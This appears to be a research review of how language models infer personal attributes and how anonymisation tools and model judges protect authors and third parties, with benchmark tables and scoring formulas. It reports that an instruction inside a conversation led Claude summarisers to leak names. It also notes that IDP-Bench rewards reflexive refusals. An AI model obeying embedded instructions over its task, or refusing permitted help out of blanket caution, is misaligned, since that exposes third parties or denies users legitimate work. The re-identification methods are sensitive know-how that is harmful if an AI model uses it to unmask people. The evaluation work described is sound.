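The Reddit profiles are private, so other researchers can't repeat the test on them. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduces a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 invented 300 people, giving each a writing style and their own values for the same eight attributes. Language models then played these people in 103 discussion threads and were told to hint at their backgrounds without stating them. This produced 7,823 comments, which 40 participants could barely distinguish from real ones (they were right 51.9% of the time).

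Models generally scored about 10% lower on invented people than on real Reddit users, and they ranked in much the same order. GPT-4 again came first of 18 models, scoring 76%. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to real people sometimes stating their age and town outright, which the invented ones were told not to do. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the invented users also post less, and more briefly, than real ones.

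SynthPAI could also be too easy because GPT-4 wrote the style descriptions, so a model may do well by recognising GPT-4's idea of how a 50-year-old plumber writes. Real text may also contain fewer of the subtle combinations that researchers construct. *QuasiLeak-Bench* looked for such combinations in congressional and court documents, and only 20 of 104 candidates passed its checks outright. Neither point affects the 85.5%, which comes from real comments, but both are reasons to distrust a high score on invented text alone.

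Larger and newer models did better in both studies, so current models can probably infer more than GPT-4, but they have been tested on different texts and tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 91% of facts right in a 2025–26 test on court judgments and online posts, although many of those facts were stated openly. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 models on conversations and found that accuracy still varied by attribute, with fewer high scores for details such as current residence and family composition.

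### People other than the author

The test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also the best evidence about third parties. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called SPIA that covers every person in a text, whereas earlier tests covered one. It contains 144 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with four people each on average, and 531 short synthetic online posts, with two each. Annotators listed the people in each document and what a reader could infer about each of them, in 15 categories such as name, nationality, occupation and employer.

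Oh and colleagues then anonymised the documents in several ways and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attack the results. It first listed the people it could find and then guessed facts about each. A correct guess scored 1, a vaguer one ("California" for Los Angeles) 0.5 and a wrong one 0. If Oᵢ is the number of facts about person i in the original and Aᵢ is the attacker's score for that person, then

protection = 1 − (ΣAᵢ / ΣOᵢ)

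Suppose a document reveals four facts about one person, two about another and three about a third. If the attacker scores 2, 1.5 and 0 for the three people, in that order, protection is 1 − 3.5/9, or 0.61 out of a maximum of 1.

A tagger trained on court judgments masked 99.7% of their direct identifiers, but the protection score was only 0.33, meaning about two-thirds of the facts could still be inferred. This strongly supports the view that removing names leaves a lot behind. It doesn't mean the attacker could name two-thirds of the people, because names make up only about a ninth of the facts and the score counts every fact equally. One of the benchmark's hardest examples is inferring that a lawyer has a degree, which is true of almost any lawyer. Another is inferring that the "President of the Fourth Section" is a judge. Anyone with a list of the court's presidents could also name the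 judge, which would be a much more serious leak.

Oh and colleagues tested how well third parties are protected when a safeguard is designed for someone else. They ran the guess-and-rewrite loop with instructions to protect one main person, either the applicant in a judgment or the writer of a post, then measured protection for that person and for everyone in the document.

| Model running the loop | Judgments: applicant | Judgments: everyone | Posts: author | Posts: everyone |
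|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.472 | 0.362 | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.450 | 0.359 | 0.795 | 0.870 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.480 | 0.432 | 0.737 | 0.831 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.396 | 0.339 | 0.709 | 0.799 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.342 | 0.308 | 0.728 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.511 | 0.701 | 0.759 |

In the judgments, five of the six models protected the applicant better than the group as a whole. The largest gap was 11 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between the applicant and everyone else is larger, because the group includes the applicant. If each judgment has one applicant, applicants are about a quarter of the people. If they also account for a quarter of the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's protection for everyone else was about 0.33, roughly 15 points below the applicant's. If the judgments reveal more about applicants than about lawyers and officials,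 as seems likely, protection for the others was even lower.

Other people seem to get less protection because the tool is aimed at one person. When GPT-4.1 was told to redact eight kinds of detail wherever they appeared, protection in the judgments was 0.638 for the applicant and 0.674 for everyone.

The pattern reverses in the posts. Oh and colleagues explain that a judgment describes its parties separately, while a short post describes other people through their relation to the author. Changing "Married life with Lisa" to "Life with others" hides both the author's marriage and Lisa. Most requests to an assistant are probably more like the posts, so a tool that protects the user will often protect the manager by accident. This is less likely when a user pastes in a complaint file or a long email thread, which, like a judgment, describes people separately.

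Training data can have the same bias towards the author, as with the SPY benchmark. Lee (2026), in *ReCoPII*, applied SPY's rule to 1,857 synthetic Korean documents, 703 of which contain at least two names that need masking. Human annotators agreed with only 26% of the "safe to keep" labels they checked, though about two-fifths of their judgments were "uncertain", which counted as disagreement. Agreement was 88% for labels based on whom each detail was about and in what role. The labelled details were names, numbers and addresses, so the study doesn't show how either method would handle a description like "the only woman on the board".

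### Stereotypes and base rates

A correct answer can rest on a stereotype, as with guessing "female" from texts about lipstick, or on a base rate (how common an attribute is in the population).

Some of GPT-4's success on Reddit could come from base rates. Sex and relationship status, which have only a few possible answers, make up 42% of the labels and have two of the three highest scores. Without them, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 85.5% to about 78%. Its 95.2% accuracy with three guesses is even weaker evidence, because if the only options for sex are male and female, two guesses are bound to include the right one. Its 86% accuracy on location is much harder to explain this way, because no base rate would lead a model to guess Melbourne.

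Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a program that always gives the most common answer, but they used US census records, where the task was to predict one attribute of a person from others. GPT-4 clearly did better, which shows that it has learned how attributes correlate in a population. This makes its guesses more accurate, but it also makes it harder to tell whether a guess rests on evidence or stereotype.

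The podcast study suggests that inference can be weak when people are not selected for having left clues. Tsaprazlis and colleagues also had models judge whether two speakers were of the same sex. On different episodes of one podcast collection, GPT-5-mini had an error rate of 38% and Llama-3.3-70B had one of 42%. On age, models were close to guessing, though the age labels came from software that agreed with human listeners only 64% of the time.

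### Wrong guesses

In the headline figures, a wrong guess counts as a harmless failure. SPIA even counts it as protection. That makes sense for the person in the text, whose real details stay hidden, but less sense for anyone else the wrong details fit, such as the innocent nurse who gets blamed for the dose.

SynthPAI also leaves out many of the texts most likely to produce a confident mistake, because it excludes those that misled a careful reader. Its people are invented, so the researchers could check the human readers' labels against the true answers. The labels matched 83% of the time, and the researchers kept only those that did, which is sensible for a benchmark.

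On the Reddit data, GPT-4's first guess was wrong for about 155 of the 1,066 labels. Offering three guesses raises the score but also produces more wrong guesses, since at least two of three different towns must be wrong. Guesses about third parties have a further source of error that guesses about authors don't, because the model has only the user's account of the third party. If the user is mistaken about where his manager lives, a model that interprets his text correctly will also get it wrong.

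## Language models against entity detectors at removing identifying details

Deleting a city's name does not hide the city if a reader can infer it from a mention of a hook turn. A fair test of a deletion tool therefore has to measure what somebody could still learn from the remaining text. RAT-Bench, which Krčo and colleagues published in February 2026, does this for typed entity detectors, such as Presidio, and for language models instructed to remove identifying details.

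RAT-Bench scores the risk only to the speaker, not to anyone the speaker mentions. It therefore provides only indirect evidence about mentioned people, such as a nurse on the night shift or a manager on the board.

### How RAT-Bench builds its texts

Each text starts from an anonymous record in a US Census Bureau survey. The record supplies nine indirect identifiers: state, sex, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. The survey gives only an age, so the researchers add a random day and month. A program picks five of the nine identifiers, then looks for a record whose five values almost single out one person in the country. This makes RAT-Bench a stress test, and its rates don't apply to ordinary people.

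The program then generates fictional direct identifiers that fit the record. It takes first names from lists of baby names for the right sex and birth year, and it uses the street addresses of restaurants in the right area so that no real home appears. It puts one of these identifiers in the text, chosen at random from a name, address, phone number, email address, social security number and card number.

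GPT-4.1 turns these details into a medical appointment, a chatbot conversation or a meeting, at one of three levels:

- **Plain.** The speaker says "I am divorced" or gives a phone number in the usual format.
- **Non-standard.** The speaker says "I'm not married any more", or reads out the phone number with an "euhm" in the middle.
- **Implied.** The speaker mentions that things changed after a split with Amy, or takes the BART to work, which suggests California.

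Implied texts contain no direct identifiers, because people don't hint at details like phone numbers. Implied texts are also about twice as long as the others, at 1,500 to 2,000 words. The main test uses 100 people.

### From recovered details to risk

After a tool has processed a text, GPT-4.1 acts as the attacker and guesses each identifier from what is left. The risk R then follows a simple rule:

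R = 1 if the attacker recovers any direct identifier

R = κ otherwise

Here κ is the estimated probability that someone in the US population who matches the recovered details is the right person. An attack succeeds if R is above 0.2, which corresponds to fewer than five candidates.

Suppose the attacker knows only that the speaker is a divorced woman in Montana, a description that fits 50,000 people (an invented but plausible number). The risk of identifying her is negligible. If the attacker also learns her exact date of birth, which is one of roughly 20,000 possible dates, only two or three people still fit. A random pick among three is right a third of the time, and RAT-Bench would count her as re-identified.

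The rule is too strict in some cases. It counts a recovered name as certain identification even if the name is as common as John Smith, and it does the same for a card number, which few readers could trace. The rule also only estimates how few people fit a description. To name the woman in Montana, someone would still need a voter list, a search engine or an acquaintance of hers.

### What the tools left behind

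Each figure is the share of people whom the attacker could re-identify. Azure is Microsoft's commercial detector, and the last row uses Anthropic's PII purifier prompt.

| Tool | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with the purifier prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |

The tools removed most names and numbers from plain text, where most of the remaining risk came from indirect identifiers. But in non-standard text, entity detectors such as Presidio often missed a name that somebody spelled out or a phone number split across a sentence. GPT-4.1 did better but still left one phone number in full because the speaker had said it in words.

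No tool reliably removed indirect identifiers. Apart from dates of birth, states and races, the tools rarely removed more than a fifth of them, even on plain text. Occupation, the closest thing in RAT-Bench to a role description, was among the identifiers they often missed. One speaker worked "specifically as a gaming services worker", and Azure deleted only "worker".

Krčo and colleagues conclude that language models offer the better trade-off between privacy and keeping the text intact. They measure how intact the text is with BLEU, which scores how closely the output matches the original, with 1 meaning identical. Azure did poorly because it deletes so much. In one transcript it removed the letters "one" from the middle of "honestly". It also removed "parents", "mom" and "friends". Those deletions are unnecessary if only the speaker needs protection, but they would hide some relational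 descriptions of third parties.

Language models have an advantage over entity detectors, but it does not hold on every measure or for every model. On ROUGE, another measure of overlap, Azure scored 0.928 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.923. Azure also left much less risk on non-standard text. The choice of model matters at least as much as the choice between a model and a detector. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the purifier prompt left 48% of people identifiable on plain text, which is worse than Presidio.

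No tool did well on implied details. The average across the twelve tools was 28%, compared with 32% for untouched text. One detector, UniNER, scored 37%, higher than the untouched text, which shows that a difference of a few points means little with 100 texts. GPT-4.1 lowered the score from 32% to 19%, which is probably more than noise, but about three-fifths of the risk remains.

The 32% figure depends on the attacker. GPT-4.1, now an old model, both wrote the texts and tried to identify the people in them. The researchers also tested newer GPT models, but GPT-5 often refused to guess. A real attacker would pick a model that didn't refuse, so a capable current model might well identify more than a third of the people in the untouched texts.

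### When the tool knows what to hide

The guess-and-rewrite loop did far better than a single prompt, but only when it had the right list of attributes. Krčo and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 and four different lists:

| List given to the loop | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 identifiers in the benchmark | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| All 15 and ten others | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| A random five of the 15 | 44% | 64% | 22% |
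| Presidio's categories | 56% | 84% | 26% |

With Presidio's categories, the loop left more risk on plain and non-standard text than Presidio did, and it used much more computing. An operator that wants to protect third parties will usually face the situation in the last two rows, because it can't list in advance everything that might identify somebody. A list of 15 attributes, for example, is unlikely to include being off sick after a fire.

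The 2% is probably also too low. GPT-4.1 made the guesses both inside the loop and in the final attack, so the loop removed the clues that GPT-4.1 tends to use, and a different model might notice others.

A complete list of identifiers also helps a single prompt. On 50 of the texts, adding all 15 identifiers to the purifier prompt reduced the rate from 30% to 14% on plain text and from 56% to 42% on non-standard text, but only from 18% to 16% on implied text. Listing an attribute such as the state doesn't help much if the model fails to infer it from a museum trip.

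Among the single prompts, the summarising prompt in Anthropic's Clio left the smallest share of people identifiable, at 4% on both plain and non-standard text and 1% on implied text. It can remove implied details because it replaces the whole conversation with at most two sentences about its topic, which discards nearly everything else. That suits a company that wants to know what people use its assistant for, but not someone who needs a complaint letter about a nurse.

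### A second country and a newer attacker

The newest results under the same risk rule come from Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, whose team includes all four RAT-Bench researchers. They rebuilt the test for Malaysia, again with 100 people, using census data from 2000 and local details such as national identity card numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the texts and attacked them. These are the re-identification rates in Malaysian English:

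| Tool | Plain | Non-standard | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91% | 35% |
| Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 18% | 59% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the purifier prompt | 21% | 24% | 7% |

In the implied column, Presidio almost eliminated identification, although it had barely changed the rate in the United States. Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced the identification rate to 1% with Rescriber, a longer prompt that lists categories such as affiliation and health, whereas GPT-4.1 with the same prompt had left 30% of the Americans identifiable.

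One likely reason is how the implied texts were made. In the first versions, the attacker could re-identify only 5% of people. The researchers then improved the prompt and corrected 61 of the 100 texts by hand to strengthen the clues, which raised the rate to 35%. The clues they suggested include towns such as Ipoh and festivals such as Hari Raya. Presidio has categories for places and dates, so it may have caught many of them. The cut-off also matters, because removing one clue out of five can raise the number of candidates from three to thirty.

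Tools can therefore sometimes remove implied details. They do better when the clue contains a word that looks sensitive, which "the only woman on the board" does not. The original 5% also shows that conversations that merely sounded natural gave away much less than those that researchers had filled with clues.

The Malaysian test gives better support to the claim that language models leave more of the text unchanged. On implied text, Claude Haiku 4.5 with the purifier prompt had a BLEU score of 0.97, and Presidio had 0.85. The gap was much wider in Malay, where Presidio's average score over plain and non-standard texts fell to 0.17, which means it destroyed most of the conversation. In one example, it still left a pension fund number untouched. Chew and colleagues used every tool with its default settings, so a company that set up Presidio for Malay could expect better results.

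### Why high recall can hide high risk

In most other tests of these tools, someone marks every sensitive span in a set of texts, and the score depends on how many the tool finds or removes, not on an estimate of risk. *GuardianAgent* (2026), for example, measures privacy as one minus the share of marked spans that survive, which is recall.

Recall gives every marked detail equal weight. Suppose that a chat contains 20 marked details about a vet. One tool removes 18 of them, including her name, her phone number and every date, so its recall is 90%. It leaves her occupation and her town, which has four vets. A random guess among them would be right one time in four, so RAT-Bench would count her as re-identified. A second tool removes only 12 details, for a recall of 60%, but they include every direct identifier, the town and the occupation. The second tool protects her much better despite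 its lower recall, because the eight details it leaves are repeated mentions of her sex, her marriage and her country, which fit millions of people.

Averages also hide how misses add up within a text. If a tool removes each direct identifier with probability r, and a text contains n of them, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − rⁿ

if the misses are independent. With a recall of 95%, that is 5% for one identifier, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. RAT-Bench shows the same effect. TEM, a tool that replaces words with randomly chosen similar ones, missed a lone direct identifier 33% of the time. With five in the text, the attacker re-identified 94% of people, slightly more than the 86% that the formula predicts. A long chat log about a colleague may mention her name dozens of times.

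### Privacy Filter on 32 datasets

Scores for marked spans are still useful for comparing how well tools find direct identifiers. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested that tool on 32 datasets in 14 languages. The comparison with GPT-4o covers only six of them, all in English. Each has 2,000 texts except the customer support set, which has 846. GLiNER is a tagger that looks for whatever categories the user names. The scores are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so a tool needs high precision and high recall to score well.

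| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Nemotron (general) | 0.559 | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (financial) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| SPY (medical) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
| SPY (legal) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

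Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all six test sets. It also beat the much larger GPT-4o on the three made up largely of neatly formatted identifiers. GPT-4o did better on medical, legal and financial text. Its scores on the other three may be too low because only exact matches count, so a model that finds an address but includes an extra word gets no credit.

Privacy Filter's recall on the six datasets was between 49% and 85%, well below the 98% that de Bourcy and colleagues reported on a synthetic benchmark. Recall was lowest on the financial documents, where Privacy Filter found formatted account numbers but missed employers' names and descriptions of benefits. An employer's name is often the detail a reader needs to identify someone described as "my manager".

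The low SPY scores are harder to interpret because SPY counts a third party's details as errors when a tool marks them. On the medical texts, Privacy Filter had 82% recall but only 32% precision.

Names were the tool's weakest category, with an average F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.78 for email addresses. On names of people in general text, the tool scored 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. A third party whose name is written in another script could get almost no protection.

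Uppala also found that a company with some labelled data may not need Privacy Filter or a large model. XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller network, overtook Privacy Filter on AI4Privacy after training on 500 labelled examples, scoring 0.888 against 0.855. On medical text, it needed about 1,000 examples to overtake Privacy Filter, and its lead was tiny.

### Names that language models miss

Language models can also miss a direct identifier, such as a name. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, bacterium or mineral. They put the names into 25 short templates to make about 60,000 texts. In one example, the writer reports finding "traces of Adomite at the work site" and then refers to "the culprit". Adomite is a surname, but most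 models took it for a substance.

Unlike RAT-Bench, this study tests systems on third parties, such as Adomite. For comparison, the researchers put 400 popular American first names into the same templates. The table gives the recall of five of the twelve systems they tested. Flair is an ordinary tagger.

| System | Popular names | Ambiguous names |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 99% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 78% |
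| Flair | 97% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 97% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 57% |

GPT-4o found only 10% of the names that resemble minerals. It also gave at least 40% of the ambiguous names different labels in different templates. Flair's result is some evidence against the assumption that a language model uses context better than a tagger.

These models are old, and the templates are deliberately confusing. In one survey, 22 volunteers classified only about half of the hardest names as people and missed a fifth of the popular ones. But missing the hardest names matters, because a rare surname identifies someone much better than a common one does.

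Instructions inside a text can make a language model leak more names. Pham and colleagues had Claude models summarise simulated conversations with Clio's prompt, which forbids proper nouns. When the user in a conversation had asked the assistant to keep a particular name intact, even if it looked like a typo, the summaries leaked ambiguous names about four times as often, apparently because the models treated the user's request as an instruction to themselves. A typed detector doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't follow instructions.

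### Indirect identifiers in clinical notes

Hospital notes are closer to the third-party problem than RAT-Bench is, because in them one person writes about another. *Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025) used 100 discharge summaries whose direct identifiers had already been removed. Two annotators marked 6,199 indirect identifiers in nine categories. The researchers trained a BERT tagger on 60 of the summaries and tested it on 25. *DP-IPI* (Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with a larger tagger, RoBERTa. Both studies give credit for partial matches.

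| Category | Examples in the test | BERT recall | RoBERTa recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times and ages | 1,006 | 97% | 97% |
| Hospital units and staff | 362 | 92% | 95% |
| Family | 73 | 96% | 100% |
| Work, insurance and criminal history | 14 | 71% | 86% |
| Events and behaviour | 30 | 23% | 37% |
| All nine categories | 1,560 | 93% | 94% |

The overall figure obscures poor detection of a rare category, as with professions in the i2b2 contest. BERT found only about seven of the 30 events, yet an event can be among the most revealing details in a summary. One example from the annotation scheme is a patient who crashed his car into a dumpster.

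BERT and RoBERTa did poorly on some categories of identifier, such as events, where BERT's F1 was 0.20 and RoBERTa's was 0.26. Their overall scores were therefore lower when every category counted equally than when every identifier did. BERT's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.55, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.87 to 0.64.

The results in the table are more encouraging for relational and role descriptions. An ordinary tagger trained on only 60 labelled summaries found nearly all mentions of relatives and staff. However, hospital notes use a limited vocabulary for these mentions, whereas almost any words can describe an event.

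DP-IPI then replaces the marked words with randomly chosen similar ones and leaves the rest alone, so an event that the tagger misses stays in the text word for word. In an invented example, "prison riot" became "home riot" but "union carpenter" did not change.

Baroud and colleagues also tried three small language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. None had an F1 above 0.51 or a recall above 47%. The models sometimes reworded spans they were supposed to copy, or extracted phrases that weren't in the summary. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison with BERT is unfair, because BERT was trained on the task and the language models were given at most three examples. The researchers suggest using language models to check what an attacker could infer from an anonymised text, which is how RAT-Bench uses them.

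### Interviews

Small language models look much better in Adeseye and colleagues' study of two sets of workplace interviews, one of 82 and the other of 93. The better model, Phi, found over 91% of the sensitive details and missed fewer than a human reviewer did. It also correctly classified 96.2% of the weak indirect identifiers in the first set and 95.1% in the second, compared with 86% and 87% for the reviewer.

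The human reviewer was slightly better at classifying strong indirect identifiers, such as roles in small teams. These identifiers matter most for a description like "the only woman on the board".

The results may differ from the hospital results because the interview models answered yes or no for each type of identifier, while the hospital models had to copy out exact phrases. The interview scores are also less certain than the size of the study suggests. The researchers evaluated ten transcripts from each set and scaled the counts up to all 175 interviews, so the comparison between people and models is based on 20 transcripts.

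## Whether language-model judges notice people who are not named

RAT-Bench and similar tests measure how much a tool removes. A language-model judge must first notice that a text points to somebody. Two benchmarks from 2026 come closest to testing this. *QuasiLeak-Bench* tests whether a model can spot harmless-looking details that reveal something in combination, but the details are about the person who wrote the message. *IDP-Bench* is about other people, but it uses models from 2024, and a model can get some of its questions right without understanding them.

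### Weak clues that work together

*QuasiLeak-Bench*, published in October 2026, consists of 5,000 synthetic messages. In each, an invented sender writes to somebody for a practical reason, such as booking a table, renting a flat or asking a manager for a suitable project. Each sender has a profile of eight attributes: age, sex, nationality, education, occupation, income, relationship status and health.

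A disclosure policy marks each attribute as one to keep, one to hide or one that doesn't matter. For example, a guest who asks for a juice box by the bed may want a clinic, but not the owner of his holiday flat, to know about his diabetes.

The messages reveal attributes through groups of two to four clues, each of which has to be weak alone but revealing with the others. To check this, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the clues and asked how confident it was in the sender's true value. If c is that confidence and b is the chance of a blind guess being right, then

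lift = (c − b) / (1 − b)

A lift of 0 is no better than guessing, and a lift of 1 is certainty. A single clue counts as "weak" if its lift is above 0 and below 0.45, and a group of clues counts as "revealing" if its lift is 0.5 or more. The difference between the two can be small. For health, where b is 0.14, a weak clue can raise the model's confidence to almost 53%, while a revealing group needs to raise it to only 57%. But the median clue had a lift of 0.24, which for health means a confidence of about 35%.

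GPT-5.5 proposed the clues first, then wrote the messages around them. When it did both in one step, a single clue often revealed the attribute. The messages average 628 words, and most contain decoys that look like clues but reveal nothing true. The policies hide the attributes behind 3,589 of the 9,099 groups, and a good judge reports only those groups.

### How the scoring works

The judge receives the message, the policy and the sender's true profile. It has to quote the clues in each hidden group and name the attribute they reveal. If the attribute is right, the judge earns

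credit = (clues found / clues in the group)² × (clues found / phrases quoted)

Suppose the guest's message implies diabetes through three clues: the juice box, a cold fridge and a list of carbohydrates in grams. A judge that quotes only the first two scores (2/3)² × 1, or 0.44. A judge that quotes all three plus an irrelevant phrase about parking scores 1 × 3/4, or 0.75. A judge that quotes all three but names the wrong attribute normally scores 0.

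The final score is an F1 out of 100. Precision is the total credit divided by the number of groups the judge reported, and recall is the total credit divided by the number of hidden groups. Reporting something the sender wanted to share counts as two false alarms.

This scoring is strict, and it depends on a subjective judgment of what counts as revealing. Two human reviewers checked each of 795 groups. Both thought the clues revealed the attribute for 77% of the groups, and neither did for 5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall was 80.5 on hidden groups that both reviewers confirmed and 65.1 on disputed ones. Some of its apparent mistakes are therefore probably reasonable disagreements.

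### How well the models did

The table gives scores for seven models, first with instructions alone and then with three solved examples.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4 | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Grok 4.5 | 57.2 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 33.5 | 46.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21.1 | 24.2 |

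Gemma 4 12B was the best model with at most 14 billion parameters, about the largest size that fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. The top five models ran on third-party servers.

Most of the small models' failures came from missing the clues altogether. In 14 of the 17 tested combinations of small model and reasoning setting, the model failed to find any usable part of more than three-quarters of the hidden groups. Other small models reported far too many groups. Qwen3-14B, with reasoning off, reported 11,261 when there were 3,589 to find.

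Reasoning mode didn't reliably help. Turning it on lowered Gemma 4 31B's score from 46.0 to 7.6, because the model then reported far fewer groups. Some models also hit the output length limit before finishing.

The larger models' recall fell only a little when the clues were at opposite ends of a message instead of in neighbouring sentences. This is encouraging for descriptions that build up gradually, although nobody tested clues spread over several messages. Recall depended much more on the attribute, with the average among the five hosted models ranging from 76.5 for education to 33.9 for income.

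### Why typed detectors scored zero

Presidio, Privacy Filter and a version of GLiNER all scored 0.0 on *QuasiLeak-Bench*. The benchmark assumes that a typed detector has already removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers. Finding those identifiers is these tools' job, and the scores provide no evidence about how well they do it.

Privacy Filter also couldn't have scored above zero. None of its eight categories matches one of the benchmark's attributes, so the researchers converted all of its labels to "other". A more generous conversion would have made little difference. With every marked phrase counted, whatever its label, Privacy Filter found 0.1% of the hidden clues and Presidio found 0.9%.

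Tools designed to find less obvious disclosures did slightly better. The best marked 27.4% of the hidden clues, and it scored only 6.2 even when a language model grouped its findings.

### From senders to third parties

Inferring diabetes from a juice box, a fridge and some carbohydrates seems similar to identifying a manager from "the only woman on the board" and "the March fire". A model that scores 75 on the first task is probably better at the second than one that scores 5.

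However, two differences make the scores a poor estimate for third parties. The first is that the judge has the sender's profile. The profile includes the guest's diabetes, so the judge only has to find the evidence, whereas an operator has no such profile of a user's manager. When the researchers gave clue groups to three other models without the answer, the models' top guess was right for 67% to 71% of the groups. The average chance of a lucky guess was 20%, so the models could clearly infer a lot from clues that somebody had already picked out.

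The other difference is that the test does not cover the candidate set, meaning the people who fit the clues. A judge could find every clue in the guest's message and still be unable to tell whether the clues fit one person or many.

### How well people spot the clues

The evidence is discouraging for operators that don't trust a model and might want a person to check the text. Four of the researchers, who specialise in language processing and privacy, took the test on 200 messages, 50 each. They scored 23.0 with the same profiles and policies as the models.

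The reviewers then saw the answers of Claude Opus 5, which had scored 60.1 on the same messages, and could revise their own. Their score rose to 53.7, still below the model's. The model had found 94 of the 126 hidden groups. The revised answers included 80 of those and only two of the 32 it had missed. The reviewers removed some irrelevant phrases from the model's answers, but also some correct ones.

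Clinicians, by contrast, found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers in hospital notes. People are fairly good at spotting a name or a date but seem much worse at spotting three ordinary phrases, several paragraphs apart, that together identify someone. A company that relies on staff to catch what its detector misses may therefore overestimate how safe it is.

Four reviewers are a small sample, and the scoring penalises anyone who gets the right impression but quotes the wrong words. The reviewers were also reading about fictional people. A colleague of the manager would immediately recognise her from "the only woman on the board". Human reviewers may therefore do worst on texts about people they have never met, and most texts in a company's chat logs are of this kind.

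### What training changes

For anyone who wants a local judge, the best result came from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with only 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 3,500 of the messages and tested it on 1,000 others from different senders. Its score rose from 7.7 to 79.8, compared with 75.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test messages. It did nearly as well on clues whose exact words had not appeared in its training, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases.

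The trained Qwen model may still have learned how GPT-5.5 plants clues. The researchers tested the judges on 20 human-written texts from Congress and the US Supreme Court, where phrases such as "I rise today" and "Thank you, Senator Reid" suggest that the speaker is a legislator. Four hosted models each found at least part of the marked clue group in 17 to 19 of the texts. The trained Qwen model did so in 9 to 12, depending on the training run, and the untrained version did so in none. Training clearly improved Qwen's results on these texts, but Qwen did not keep the lead it had over the hosted models on the benchmark.

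A developer could train a similar model to notice third parties, and a few thousand requests might be enough if the labels covered every person in each request.

### What happens when the data is about other people

*IDP-Bench*, published in June 2026, tests something closer to this. A language model rewrote scenarios from PrivacyLens so that each involved information about several people, such as a group photo, a contact list or a shared calendar. This produced 97 usable scenarios, each affecting one to five people besides the main one and ending with a vague instruction to share something.

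Eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families answered nine questions about each scenario in five wordings. Two of them, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, also graded all the answers, including their own. Six models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people, but seven scored below 74% when they had to list the others affected ("secondary subjects" in the benchmark).

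The table shows three of the models, with a range where the two markers disagreed. The last row is for a hypothetical program that ignores the scenario. It always answers "yes" when asked about shared ownership and "no", with a stock sentence about consent, when asked whether sharing is appropriate.

| | Listed the others affected | Recognised shared ownership | Judged sharing inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
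| Llama 3.1 8B | 55–59% | 97–98% | 74–77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79–80% | 98% | 75–76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73–74% | 91% | 88–90% |
| Program that ignores the scenario | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The program wins two of the three columns because their correct answers never change. In every scenario, the information concerns more than one person and passing it on is wrong. A model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will do well on ownership, and one that is overly cautious about privacy will do well on appropriateness. Neither tendency would lower its score, because no scenario involves information that concerns only one person or is fine to share, so even an assistant that refused to help anyone write to their manager could get top marks.

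The researchers looked into the reflexive "no". If models were reasoning about the people affected, one would expect them to judge sharing more accurately after listing those people correctly. But their accuracy was 77% to 79% overall and 77% to 80% in the scenarios where they had listed everyone correctly under all five wordings. The researchers suggest that judging appropriateness is a separate skill that draws on a general awareness of privacy norms, but a habit of saying "no" would explain the numbers equally well.

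Asking a model to list the people affected is a better test, because the model can't pass by giving the same answer every time. But one version of the question, "Besides the primary subject, whose information is also involved?", implies that there is somebody to find, a hint that a judge reading a real request doesn't get.

The people can also be too easy to find. In one scenario, a social worker called Jane wants to post a collage of photos from a community event. The text labels her clients "Client 1" to "Client 5", and Llama 3.1 70B got full marks by copying the five labels. This task is closer to finding names than to noticing someone described only as "the only nurse on the night shift".

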